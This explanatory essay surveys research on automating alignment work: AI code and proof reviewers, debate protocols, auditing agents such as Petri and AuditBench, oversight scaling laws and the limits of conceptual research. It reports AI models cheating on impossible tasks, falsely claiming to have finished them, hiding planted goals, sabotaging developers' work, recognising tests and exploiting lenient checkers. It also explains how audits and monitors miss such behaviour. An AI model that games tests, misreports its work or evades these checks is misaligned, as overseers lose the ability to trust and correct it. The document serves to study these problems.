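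More searching may not close this difference. A method from the middle of the deception ranking scored 5.4 in the same audits, no worse than the winner. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of two faults, so they can't tell whether progress had stopped or only slowed. There may be a limit to how much their benchmarks could teach the model about honesty, and gains in score past that limit may have reflected details of the tests.

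Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests hidden until the end, as the study did. But a hidden test becomes less useful each time someone uses it to choose between methods. The team used its hidden benchmarks to choose which methods to audit, so Petri is better evidence for those methods. If Anthropic regularly trained models towards Petri scores, as it did in the Sonnet experiment, it would need another test to know whether the models had really improved.

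### Somebody has to write the test

The agents started after people had done much of the difficult work. Researchers had already noticed each fault, decided what counted as an example, and written benchmarks. The people running the study then read about 25 questions and 25 model responses for each benchmark to check that the labels were correct and that the model was showing the fault rather than misunderstanding the question. They also excluded benchmarks on which a model already scored above 90% or below 5%. As models improve, people will have to replace tests that have become too easy.

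More serious faults may be harder to test for. Suppose a model would sabotage its developer's work only if it were sure that nobody was watching. A useful benchmark would have to convince the model that it was unobserved, and a perfect score could mean either that the model was safe or that it had recognised the test. An agent could therefore raise the score by making the model better at recognising tests. For the larger models, the researchers rejected any repair that made a model more likely to say it was being tested, but this check would miss a model that recognised the test without saying so.

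Slow experiments would also remove much of the agents' advantage. The agents could try about 150 methods for each fault because training took only half an hour. Some faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each experiment took two days, five agents would need 60 days to run 150. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than general ability, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training AI to predict which experiments will succeed, so that agents run only the most promising ones.

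Judging whether a test measures the right thing is itself alignment research, and nobody has a benchmark for it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) warns that an automated researcher's mistakes can go unnoticed on tasks like this, which people judge poorly. AI could still do part of the work. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a new fault into a realistic test. Somebody would first have to find the fault, perhaps by having AI systems search for it.

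## AI reviewers and auditors of other AI systems

A model that is superhuman at reading code might find the one bad line in a program of half a million lines, and a person could then judge that line without reading the rest. OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment plan relied on this kind of help. Software companies already use AI reviewers every day, though nobody has shown they are superhuman.

Checking work may be easier than producing it. A programmer may have to try many changes to fix a bug, but a single input that crashes the program proves that a fix doesn't work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this idea at OpenAI. An AI reviewer caught a large share of the serious bugs in the test, using a small fraction of the computing that the code's AI author had used. People had already confirmed all of these bugs, so the test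 doesn't measure how many undiscovered ones the reviewer would miss.

Checking can also be very hard. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, someone who reads 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of reading that step. Even a reader who knows the conclusion is false may have no idea which step is wrong, especially if each step is a hard problem in itself.

### Finding bugs in code

In early work, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors hid bugs in programs and rated whether each critique caught the hidden bug, left out other serious problems, or complained about bugs that didn't exist. A critic could usually catch more bugs by writing a longer critique that covered more points, so its catch rate is informative only alongside its false alarm rate.

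Researchers measure the two with recall, the share of real faults that a reviewer reports, and precision, the share of reported faults that are real. Trębacz and colleagues chose higher precision at the cost of some recall for the reviewer that OpenAI now offers to programmers, because people stop using a reviewer that keeps bothering them about nothing. They estimate the value of a comment as:

value = P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

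For example, suppose a missed bug would waste 60 minutes, a comment takes 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 5 minutes. A comment with a 60% chance of being right saves 24 minutes on average, while one with a 20% chance wastes 2. If the fault could be deliberate sabotage that would waste 1,000 hours of work, even a 2% chance of being right would justify many hours of checking. A safety reviewer should therefore report much weaker suspicions than a reviewer of everyday code.

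By October 2025, OpenAI's AI code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Inside the company, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. Programmers may ignore a correct comment about something trivial, so the other comments weren't necessarily all false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many bugs human reviewers would have caught in the same code.

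*ProjDevBench* (2026) compares an AI reviewer with human reviewers at judging whether a program breaks a stated requirement. The AI agreed with the majority of the human reviewers 85% of the time, which is good, but it disagreed with them on about one program in seven. More detailed prompts may not help. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that they can make models report faults in correct code and defend the mistake with a persuasive explanation.

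### Finding errors in proofs

A proof assistant can check a proof written in Lean, but mathematicians and AI systems still write most proofs in ordinary language. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey et al., 2026) cites a finding that Google's Gemini Deep Think, which won Olympiad gold in 2025, was only 50% accurate at grading Olympiad proofs. A model that is excellent at solving problems can therefore still be poor at grading other people's solutions.

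AI checkers also tend to accept too many wrong answers. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a test on contest mathematics in which a model accepted 33.6% of the wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. If 10% of the solutions to a set of hard problems were right, only about 22% of the solutions this checker accepted would be right. Some older models accepted far more wrong answers when the answers contained a meaningless symbol or a stock opening phrase, so a model rewarded for answers that such a checker accepts could learn to add the symbol or phrase instead of solving the problem.

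Barkallah and colleagues get better results by having a model break a proof into short blocks and check each one separately. Each block has its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. In one Olympiad proof, an early lemma showed that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set could contain 1 and −2. The mistake is easy to overlook in a long proof but easy to notice when the checker has to compare the two statements.

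Running the check eight times, and counting a step as wrong if any run flagged it, caught about 90% of the wrong steps in a set of AI-written contest proofs. An ordinary AI judge that read whole proofs caught about as many but raised more false alarms. Repeating a check does make false alarms more common, however. If one run wrongly flags a correct proof 5% of the time and the runs are independent, at least one of eight runs will flag it 34% of the time.

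The block method had a clearer advantage on 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected. The authors had initially missed all of these errors, so a checker that finds even some of them is useful. Some of its apparent false alarms may also be real errors that no author has admitted yet. Still, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) notes that experts confirm some of the errors AI checkers report in published papers, but that many of the reports are wrong.

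An AI checker that strictly verifies each step of a proof can catch nearly all invalid proofs, at the expense of failing to verify some valid ones. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested such a checker on 21 research-level proofs. The checker rejected every invalid proof but failed to verify three valid ones. Checkers that read each proof as a whole had missed errors that relied on false claims in areas of mathematics where the model's knowledge was weak. The 21 proofs were carefully chosen and are too few to give a reliable error rate.

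### Debate before a weaker judge

A critic's objection may be too technical for a person to judge. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate to address this problem. One AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and they narrow the dispute until they reach a question a person can settle.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. The reviewing AI claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding AI traces the function step by step, and the reviewing AI objects to one call to a software library. The coding AI cites the library's manual. The reviewing AI replies that the company runs a different version. A person can look up the version and decide which AI is right without understanding the rest of the program.

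The weakness of this method is that a dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard ones, so that both sides know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it. The honest debater then loses because it can't point to the mistake. Researchers saw this happen in earlier debate experiments.

In prover–estimator debate, the prover, Alice, breaks her argument into smaller claims, and the estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that neither of them can find it, Bob can give her claims lower probabilities, and she can't show that any particular probability is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, using not much more computation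 than she does.

The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. Suppose Alice's conclusion requires 100 claims to be true, and they all are. Bob gives each a probability of 99%, which is almost exactly right. If the claims are independent, his estimates imply only a 37% chance that all 100 are true, so her argument fails even though she can't show that he made any serious mistake. The same small doubts barely weaken an argument that needs to pass only most of 100 separate tests.

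The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only "stable" arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities change slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this restriction because rejecting a correct argument is usually safer than accepting a false one. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

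These are theorems about idealised debaters, and they give no error rate for real models or human judges. They also assume that the judge answers the small questions at the end correctly. Human judges could get these wrong, since participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that truthful debaters may also do harm, for example by revealing private information during the debate.

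### Auditing agents

An auditor of an AI model often doesn't know what sort of fault to look for. Researchers test auditors by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether the auditors find it. In one test, Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed an automated scorer would reward, and to hide this goal. Anthropic then gave the model to four teams of researchers, who between them analysed its training data, examined its internal workings and tested its behaviour. Three of the teams found the goal.

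Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI investigator found a model's hidden goal in only 13% of runs. The agent often fixated on its first guess. When many copies worked in parallel and another agent combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The comparison with humans is rough, because only four human teams tried the challenge and Anthropic also used it while developing the agent.

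Another agent in the project wrote tests for behaviours that a researcher named. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs, and it did worst on subtle or rare behaviours. A third agent held hundreds of conversations with a model at once and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read many transcripts that might or might not have been worrying.

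In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, the open-source auditing tool that Chen and colleagues used to test their repairs. It works as follows:

1. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as a company whose AI assistant discovers that its managers are hiding something.
2. An auditor model plays the users, invents the files and software that the tested model can use, and rewinds the conversation to try something else when an approach fails.
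3. A judge model scores each conversation on 36 qualities, such as deceiving the user.
4. The researcher reads the conversations with the most worrying scores.

Petri, an AI testing tool originally developed by Anthropic, mainly saves time. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an experiment that had taken more than an afternoon to build from scratch and took about 15 minutes with the tool. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, it handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

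Petri's judge can miss subtle misbehaviour and flag harmless behaviour. The tested model may also recognise the test and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that more realistic scenarios and a filter for implausible messages produced a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. Anthropic has no direct evidence about models that notice the test but don't say so. The changes also made some opportunities for misbehaviour so inconspicuous that models missed them, so a good score in those conversations is little evidence that the model behaves well.

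Anthropic has also tested whether its audits wrongly flag harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations per audit. A human auditor who didn't know which models were which had two hours to read the results. He identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

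Petri's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its judge had flagged the sabotage in almost every individual conversation where it happened, and sometimes flagged the model's explicit statement that it wanted to harm Anthropic. But this evidence was lost when Petri summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed other odd behaviour. The human auditor succeeded by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so a secretive one would be harder to catch.

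AuditBench, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), is a benchmark of 56 models that have planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and were trained not to confess them. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the most effective tool, in which another AI wrote many varied openings for the tested model to continue.

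That tool worked more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models also had the stronger training against confessing. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the investigator would suspect a model that has none. The benchmark also has no human baseline.

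### Explaining what happens inside a model

An auditor that only talks to a model may miss a goal that the model hides in conversation. Traces of that goal may still be present in the model's internal activity, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. People can't interpret so many numbers by hand, so researchers use AI to help. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that separates the activity into features, which often correspond to recognisable topics. An activation oracle is a language model that describes the activity in ordinary words.

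Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator five tools that read or change a model's internal activity. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on comparable models trained on conversations, and often made the investigator worse on models with the stronger training against confessing. The activation oracle was one of the two best tools and beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

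Anthropic's earlier agent had needed interpretability tools to find the hidden goal. One possible reason for the difference is that the model it audited had learned about its goal partly from documents, and these tools also worked best on models of that type in AuditBench. Results from one kind of planted fault may therefore be a poor guide to faults that arise naturally.

Sometimes a tool revealed the hidden behaviour but the investigator still failed because it used the tool too little, couldn't distinguish the useful clue from the noise, or didn't turn the clue into the right guess. Better explanations won't fix this unless the auditor, AI or human, also gets better at using them. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't give the same tools to human specialists, who might have used them better.

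### When the overseer is weaker

Developers will eventually need to check models more capable than any reviewer they trust. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the chance of success falls as that difference grows. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it, and gave each model an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess, for each role. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

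*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has a 9% chance. These ratings measure skill at the specific game, which may rise faster or slower than a model's general ability. Engels and colleagues assume that skill stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off when further gains in ability stop helping. They measure general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

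The table gives their estimates for an opponent 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

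A judge who guessed at random in debate would be right 50% of the time, so debate's figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others. The trends are more encouraging. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading judges. In the code game, the opponents improved faster than the reviewers, but mainly because more capable models more often produced a hidden fault that worked, and those faults were no harder to spot.

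Developers could also use a chain of models, each checking one slightly more capable than itself, but every check would have to succeed. Suppose skill at a game rises point for point with general ability, and the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. The overseer would have a 50% chance of success against an opponent 400 points more able. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each of the two checks would succeed 76% of the time, and both would succeed 58% of the time. Splitting the gap evenly into three checks would lower the total to 56%. If the overseer had no advantage at equal ability, a single check would succeed 9% of the time and a chain of two only 6%.

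These percentages are rough because they extend trends from models current in early 2025, which were instructed to act hostile. A chain of checks might also be weaker than the formula suggests, because a mistake in training one model could affect how well it checks the next.

### From checking code to judging behaviour

Skill at mathematics and code should help an auditor with part of the job. Much sabotage happens in code, and Petri's judge nearly always recognised it in a single conversation. Deciding what thousands of conversations implied about a model was harder. Similarly, a good proof checker can follow every step of a research paper and still judge poorly whether it matters. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026), a study of AI peer reviewers, notes that they seem weak at recognising whether research is new.

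No experiment here directly tests whether training a model on mathematics makes it a better judge of behaviour. Developers shouldn't assume that it does, since even Gemini's ability to solve Olympiad problems didn't make it good at grading them. There is also no exact standard for training a model to judge behaviour. Reasonable people disagree, for example, about whether an assistant that reports its employer's wrongdoing to outsiders has misbehaved.

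### Shared blind spots

OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer use the same underlying model. If the model can't detect that a method is unsafe, it may use the method when writing code and approve it when reviewing. Developers acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments about code written entirely by AI, compared with 53% for code written by people. The reviewer also found fewer of the known bugs in AI-written code, and its performance on that code fell faster when it had less computing power. Shared blind spots could explain these results, but the bugs in AI-written code may instead be harder to find. Trębacz and colleagues consider the results for AI-written and human-written code similar enough that oversight hasn't weakened in any important way.

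AI judges can also favour models from their own developer. When Anthropic compared five models as Petri judges, GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models more lenient scores than the other judges did, but mostly agreed with them about other developers' models. The two judges whose scores agreed most were both Claude models. A study reported by Transformer found that models also overrate the safety and correctness of their own actions. If such models help train their successors, the successors may inherit their blind spots.

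Using AI judges from several companies helps, but less than it would if their mistakes were independent. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading AI judges make such similar mistakes that together they are worth about two independent votes. If each judge missed 20% of faults, nine independent judges would all miss about one fault in two million, while two would both miss one in 25.

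Comparing AI reviewers also can't reveal the mistakes they all make. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 17 solutions on which two AI reviewers disagreed and found that the cheaper one had accepted ten that lacked an important step. The study found these mistakes only because the other reviewer objected. To estimate how many faults every reviewer misses, a developer has to plant some or pay experts to examine a random sample of the work that all the reviewers approved.

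## Alignment research whose results cannot be checked

Developers can test code reviewers by planting faults and counting how many they find, but there is no similar test for judgments about whether next year's model will be safe or whether an honesty benchmark really measures honesty. Researchers can only think about such questions, argue, and settle on a view. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith calls this conceptual research, and he defines it by how people can evaluate the work rather than by how hard the thinking was. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

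Some of the most important safety work is conceptual, such as deciding which dangers to prepare for and whether test results justify releasing a model. AI systems that are superhuman at proofs and code could produce far more results, but someone would still have to decide what the results mean.

### How well-intentioned research could mislead

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider a developer that uses each model to help check the next. People and many copies of the current model study its successor, then estimate the probability that the successor is scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the probability is low enough, the developer puts the successor to work, including on assessing the model after that. Even if the first model in the series isn't scheming, they argue, the plan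 could fail:

1. Nobody can directly measure whether a very capable model is safe, because that would mean giving it real chances to do serious harm.
2. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and signals from inside the model, and have to judge what these reveal.
3. People often get such judgements wrong without realising it, so they can't reliably train or supervise AI systems to make them.
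4. AI-written research may contain more hidden mistakes than human research, and those mistakes are more likely to have a common cause.
5. The combined evidence could therefore convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI system was trying to cause harm.

The danger here is that researchers fail to align the next model and nobody notices. If they knew they had failed, they could at least hold it back.

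Scientists have often been wrong together. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave this up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. Physics recovered because physicists could keep testing their ideas, while fields where tests are less conclusive, such as psychology, have corrected themselves less well. A developer who wrongly concludes that a dangerous model is safe may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

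Judgement is also needed in tasks that look routine. A developer who has an agent search a model for bad behaviour also leaves the agent to choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to invent, and how to interpret ambiguous responses.

### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to find

Developers train models partly on whether people approve of the models' work. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in its research and reviewers would catch 80 of them. If training removes exactly those 80, reviewers will catch none of the remaining 20 and may well trust the model more than before.

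Bowkis and colleagues give several other reasons to expect hidden errors. AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may have to rush, and some of the agents' arguments may eventually be too hard for anyone to follow. If an agent invents a flawed measure of safety, every later project that tries to improve the measure inherits the flaw.

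Current models sometimes produce misleading work when they can't succeed. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of its attempts. These cases were easy to catch because the testers knew the tasks were impossible. They support the claim that AI research will contain errors, but Bowkis and colleagues have no direct comparison showing that errors in AI research are harder to find than those in human research. A scheming model could also deliberately hide flaws or withhold its best work.

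### Ten studies with the same flaw

Mistakes with a common cause can make strong evidence worthless. Suppose ten studies all support the conclusion that a new model is safe. Each has a 10% chance of a fatal flaw, and any sound study would have revealed a dangerous model. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten studies are flawed is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and an error in that theory is the only possible flaw, the chance is one in ten.

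Most real cases would be somewhere in between. Let *s* be the chance of a shared flaw that ruins every study, and let *r* be each study's chance of a separate, independent flaw that ruins only that study. The chance that all ten fail is *s* + (1 − *s*)*r*¹⁰. If each study has a 10% chance of failing overall and *s* is 1%, then *r* is about 9%. The chance that all ten fail is then about 1%, a hundred million times higher than if all the failures were independent. Adding another 90 studies that share the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

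When a safety argument needs every study to be right, shared flaws make it less likely to fail than independent flaws would, given the same chance of a flaw in each study. If each of ten studies has a 10% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one is fatally flawed is 65% if they fail independently and 10% if they can fail only together. An assessor therefore has to know how the argument uses the studies as well as what they have in common.

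Safety engineers in other fields sometimes draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of which uncertainties depend on which others. The diagram can only show connections that somebody has noticed, so it misses any assumption that nobody realises the studies share. The connections can also change suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once. A developer could simplify the analysis by relying on a few key studies, but would then have to trust whoever chose them.

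### Building a trustworthy researcher first

In April 2025, Carlsmith was more hopeful. He thinks developers should first aim for what Jan Leike calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). This is an AI system that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, and may be much easier. It could then do the remaining research far faster than people could, though people might still review its work.

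People can decide whether to trust such a system by evaluating its work or the process that produced it. For a textbook on string theory, they could try to follow the physics, or look at the professors' reputations and who reviewed the book. Most evaluations combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed alibi partly because few people could invent such a consistent story, but the same alibi would be much weaker evidence if the suspect were superintelligent.

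People usually have good reason to think a human colleague is trying to do good research. They have less reason to think so about an AI system, so they need to check its work more carefully. AI debate and similar methods can help, but Carlsmith doubts they would let a large team of untrained online workers judge new string theory research. He thinks work at the level of top human experts is much easier to evaluate than work far beyond it, and an alignment MVP only needs to match those experts.

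He is most optimistic about automating alignment experiments, which resemble ordinary science but run at the speed of a computer. Conceptual research worries him more because people have a poor record of settling disputes in philosophy, politics and predictions about the distant future. Even so, he thinks that automated experiments could help people learn when to trust AI on conceptual questions:

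- Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reach the same results with the model's help.
- They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find them.
- They could test predictions about society on events that happened after a model's training data ends, or on a simulated society whose future they can run and observe.

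He argues that this isn't circular, because people don't need to do much physics to build an AI that can do physics. He is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP requires no major conceptual advances beyond what experiments can test, but he expects a safe superintelligence to require many more.

The plan depends on good judgement carrying over from questions with known answers to questions without them. Bowkis and colleagues give an example of how this could fail. A developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model could become excellent at predicting their results and still not help anyone find out whether another model is honest.

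### What ordinary science already takes for granted

A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking much more than he allowed. The reader had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb their chemical messengers and found estimates of about one millisecond and about ten. The reader thought one group had instead measured how long a messenger takes to clear the gap between cells, which can happen before any cell reabsorbs it. Repeating the experiments would have confirmed both numbers, so somebody had to notice the mistake by thinking about what each experiment measured. The reader expected some alignment experiments to have the same fault.

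Carlsmith replied that people could test this explanation once somebody had suggested it, so it wasn't conceptual research in his sense. The reader answered that such testing is possible only when an AI system makes a suggestion. People can usually check a model's claim that a study overlooks something important, but they can't confirm its claim that nothing is missing. The reader had already seen models praise an analysis without mentioning a basic confusion in it.

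This objection is especially serious for safety assessments, where the worst mistake may be to omit a danger that nobody thought of. Carlsmith answered that developers have a similar problem whenever they want good suggestions from an AI, including ones for building more capable models. He is right, but the problem is less serious there, because a company that misses a better way to train a model loses only some money and time.

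Carlsmith also takes some comfort from commercial incentives. Businesses want AI that can do hard-to-evaluate work, such as planning a strategy or developing new medicines, so companies will try to solve the evaluation problem anyway. Another reader thought businesses could avoid the problem. An owner could give an AI $100,000 and promise to reward it for turning the money into $1 billion, then wait a year for lawyers and accountants to uncover any wrongdoing before giving the reward. The owner wouldn't have to understand any of the AI's decisions. This method can't be used to find out whether an AI will seize power, because by then it might be too late to withhold the reward. Carlsmith doubted that developers could easily train on results that take so long to arrive, but he accepted that alignment research may be inherently harder to automate than research on making AI more capable.

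### Getting what people can measure

A critic had raised a similar problem in 2021, when Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, in which non-experts train a model that knows more than they do. The critic expected such training to produce work that looked good to its human judges without being good. For example, someone might ask an AI to design a fusion power plant and approve a design that works, without thinking to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb.

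The critic thought there was an 80% chance that Cotra's problem could not be solved in general without major conceptual progress. Cotra agreed that convincing but bad work was a major danger. But she thought that trying to solve the problem could lead to the missing ideas, and that too few people had tried for anyone to know how hard it was.

Another reader doubted that sandwiching could work for moral questions, because it treats the experts' standard as the right one. If the non-experts oppose abortion and the experts support a right to it, they may differ in values rather than knowledge, so a model that moves towards the experts' view hasn't necessarily become more accurate.

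In 2026 Paul Christiano described how these problems might look in a crisis. He fears that AI's strategic advice and conceptual research may remain "slop" that only looks good in the short term, even as AI speeds up other work. People would then have to do more of the difficult thinking while emergencies took up most of their time. They might also be unable to tell whether an AI's warning about another system was real. Even good solutions might be too unfamiliar to understand and trust quickly enough.

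### How well AI judges arguments

Experts often agree on whether a philosophical argument is good even when they disagree about its conclusion, so their ratings offer a partial test of how well AI models judge arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of positions in subjects such as ethics, AI safety and decision theory. Experts rated each critique for strength, correctness and other qualities, and the researchers compared these ratings with ratings by AI models.

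One position is that a moral duty can be derived from facts alone. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains a moral claim. Three experts rated the strength of this objection 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. The experts rated it low because the first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim comes in with the second premise, that all her beliefs are true.

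More capable models generally did better, but having them reason at length usually didn't help. This suggests the training behind AI's success in mathematics did less for this kind of judgement, at least in the models of 2025. But the benchmark is imperfect. One researcher rated almost every critique, and a model might score well just by recognising writing style, because most of the AI-written critiques were weak and most of the long ones by the researchers were strong.

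In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested a skill that researchers would need to define something like deception. They started with simple definitions of 20 everyday concepts. One copy of a model looked for a counterexample, another revised the definition to deal with it, and the process repeated. For the definition "A game is an activity done for fun", a model suggested a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game, and everybody accepted this counterexample.

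Five people with philosophical training judged 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had produced, and on average they accepted 32%. Opus accepted 60% of the same counterexamples. The raters agreed with 90% of its rejections but, on average, with only 47% of its acceptances. A rejection from Opus was therefore fairly reliable, but Opus accepted nearly half of the counterexamples that the raters rejected, so it was too lenient to filter out bad ones.

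Longer games hardly improved the definitions. When models from three companies took turns for 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but Opus's scores showed little gain in accuracy after the second round. The share of counterexamples that Opus rated valid fell from 48% to 9%, so by the end most revisions responded to invalid counterexamples. A safety team that used these models to refine a definition of deception might get a long list of special cases and mistake it for progress.

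The human raters also disagreed with each other about as often as they disagreed with Opus. Drucker and Mahowald didn't have people play 50 rounds, so we don't know whether people would have done better. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge arguments better. But on a task closer to safety research, METR found in 2026 that none of the evaluations AI models designed were useful to its staff, which suggests that the models were still weak at deciding what to measure.

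### Whether people would do better

One reply is that human research has the same weaknesses. Alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, and they too share assumptions and overlook dangers. Bowkis and colleagues accept this. An AI's research is therefore worth using, even if it is flawed, when it is better than what people could produce in the time available.

Human researchers differ in their education, experience and opinions, and rivals look for faults in each other's work. A thousand copies of one model vary much less, and even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes when used as judges. If a developer replaces a varied group of people with copies of one model, the developer's assessments could become less reliable even if the model makes fewer mistakes than the average researcher. This is a good reason to keep some independent human assessments,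 but a weaker reason to reject AI research altogether, since people working without AI may be too slow to find alignment problems at all.

### Testing AI on settled questions

Developers could also test an AI's judgement on questions that researchers have already settled. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes, code and meeting records from the middle of a finished research project, then comparing its next steps with what the human researchers did. The agent must not have seen the results in training. In another test, one team would hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI help.

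These tests are good at identifying models that shouldn't be trusted, but they can't show that a model is safe to rely on. A model that judged 50 past cases without a mistake could still get about 6% of similar cases wrong, at the usual 95% confidence level. Alignment is also a young field with few settled questions, and those are probably easier to check than the ones that matter most for a superintelligence. A model that learned to satisfy human judges could look reliable on every past question where people can recognise the right answer, then fail on the first question where the convincing answer is wrong.

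### Leaving the judgement to people

People could instead do the conceptual work themselves and delegate the rest. The Anthropic study of measurable alignment failures worked roughly this way, since people chose the faults and benchmarks before the agents started. This approach also fits Carlsmith's view that people may be able to do most of the conceptual work needed for an alignment MVP. Turning parts of a problem into mathematics would leave people less to judge, but they would still have to judge whether the mathematics captured the problem.

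The amount of material could still overwhelm human reviewers. Agents in the Anthropic study tested 1,601 training methods, and a researcher who spent an hour on each would need 40 working weeks to examine them all. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check properly. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would indicate how much of the original research they preserved. However, if the original studies all contained the same mistake, the new ones could repeat it.

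People can also do some of the thinking in advance. In 2016 Christiano described how he expected advanced AI to work, and he thinks the description fits the systems of 2026 well. He expects the next systems to differ less from today's than today's differ from those of 2016. If he is right, researchers can usefully plan now for the failure of current alignment methods, while they still have time to argue about what to do.
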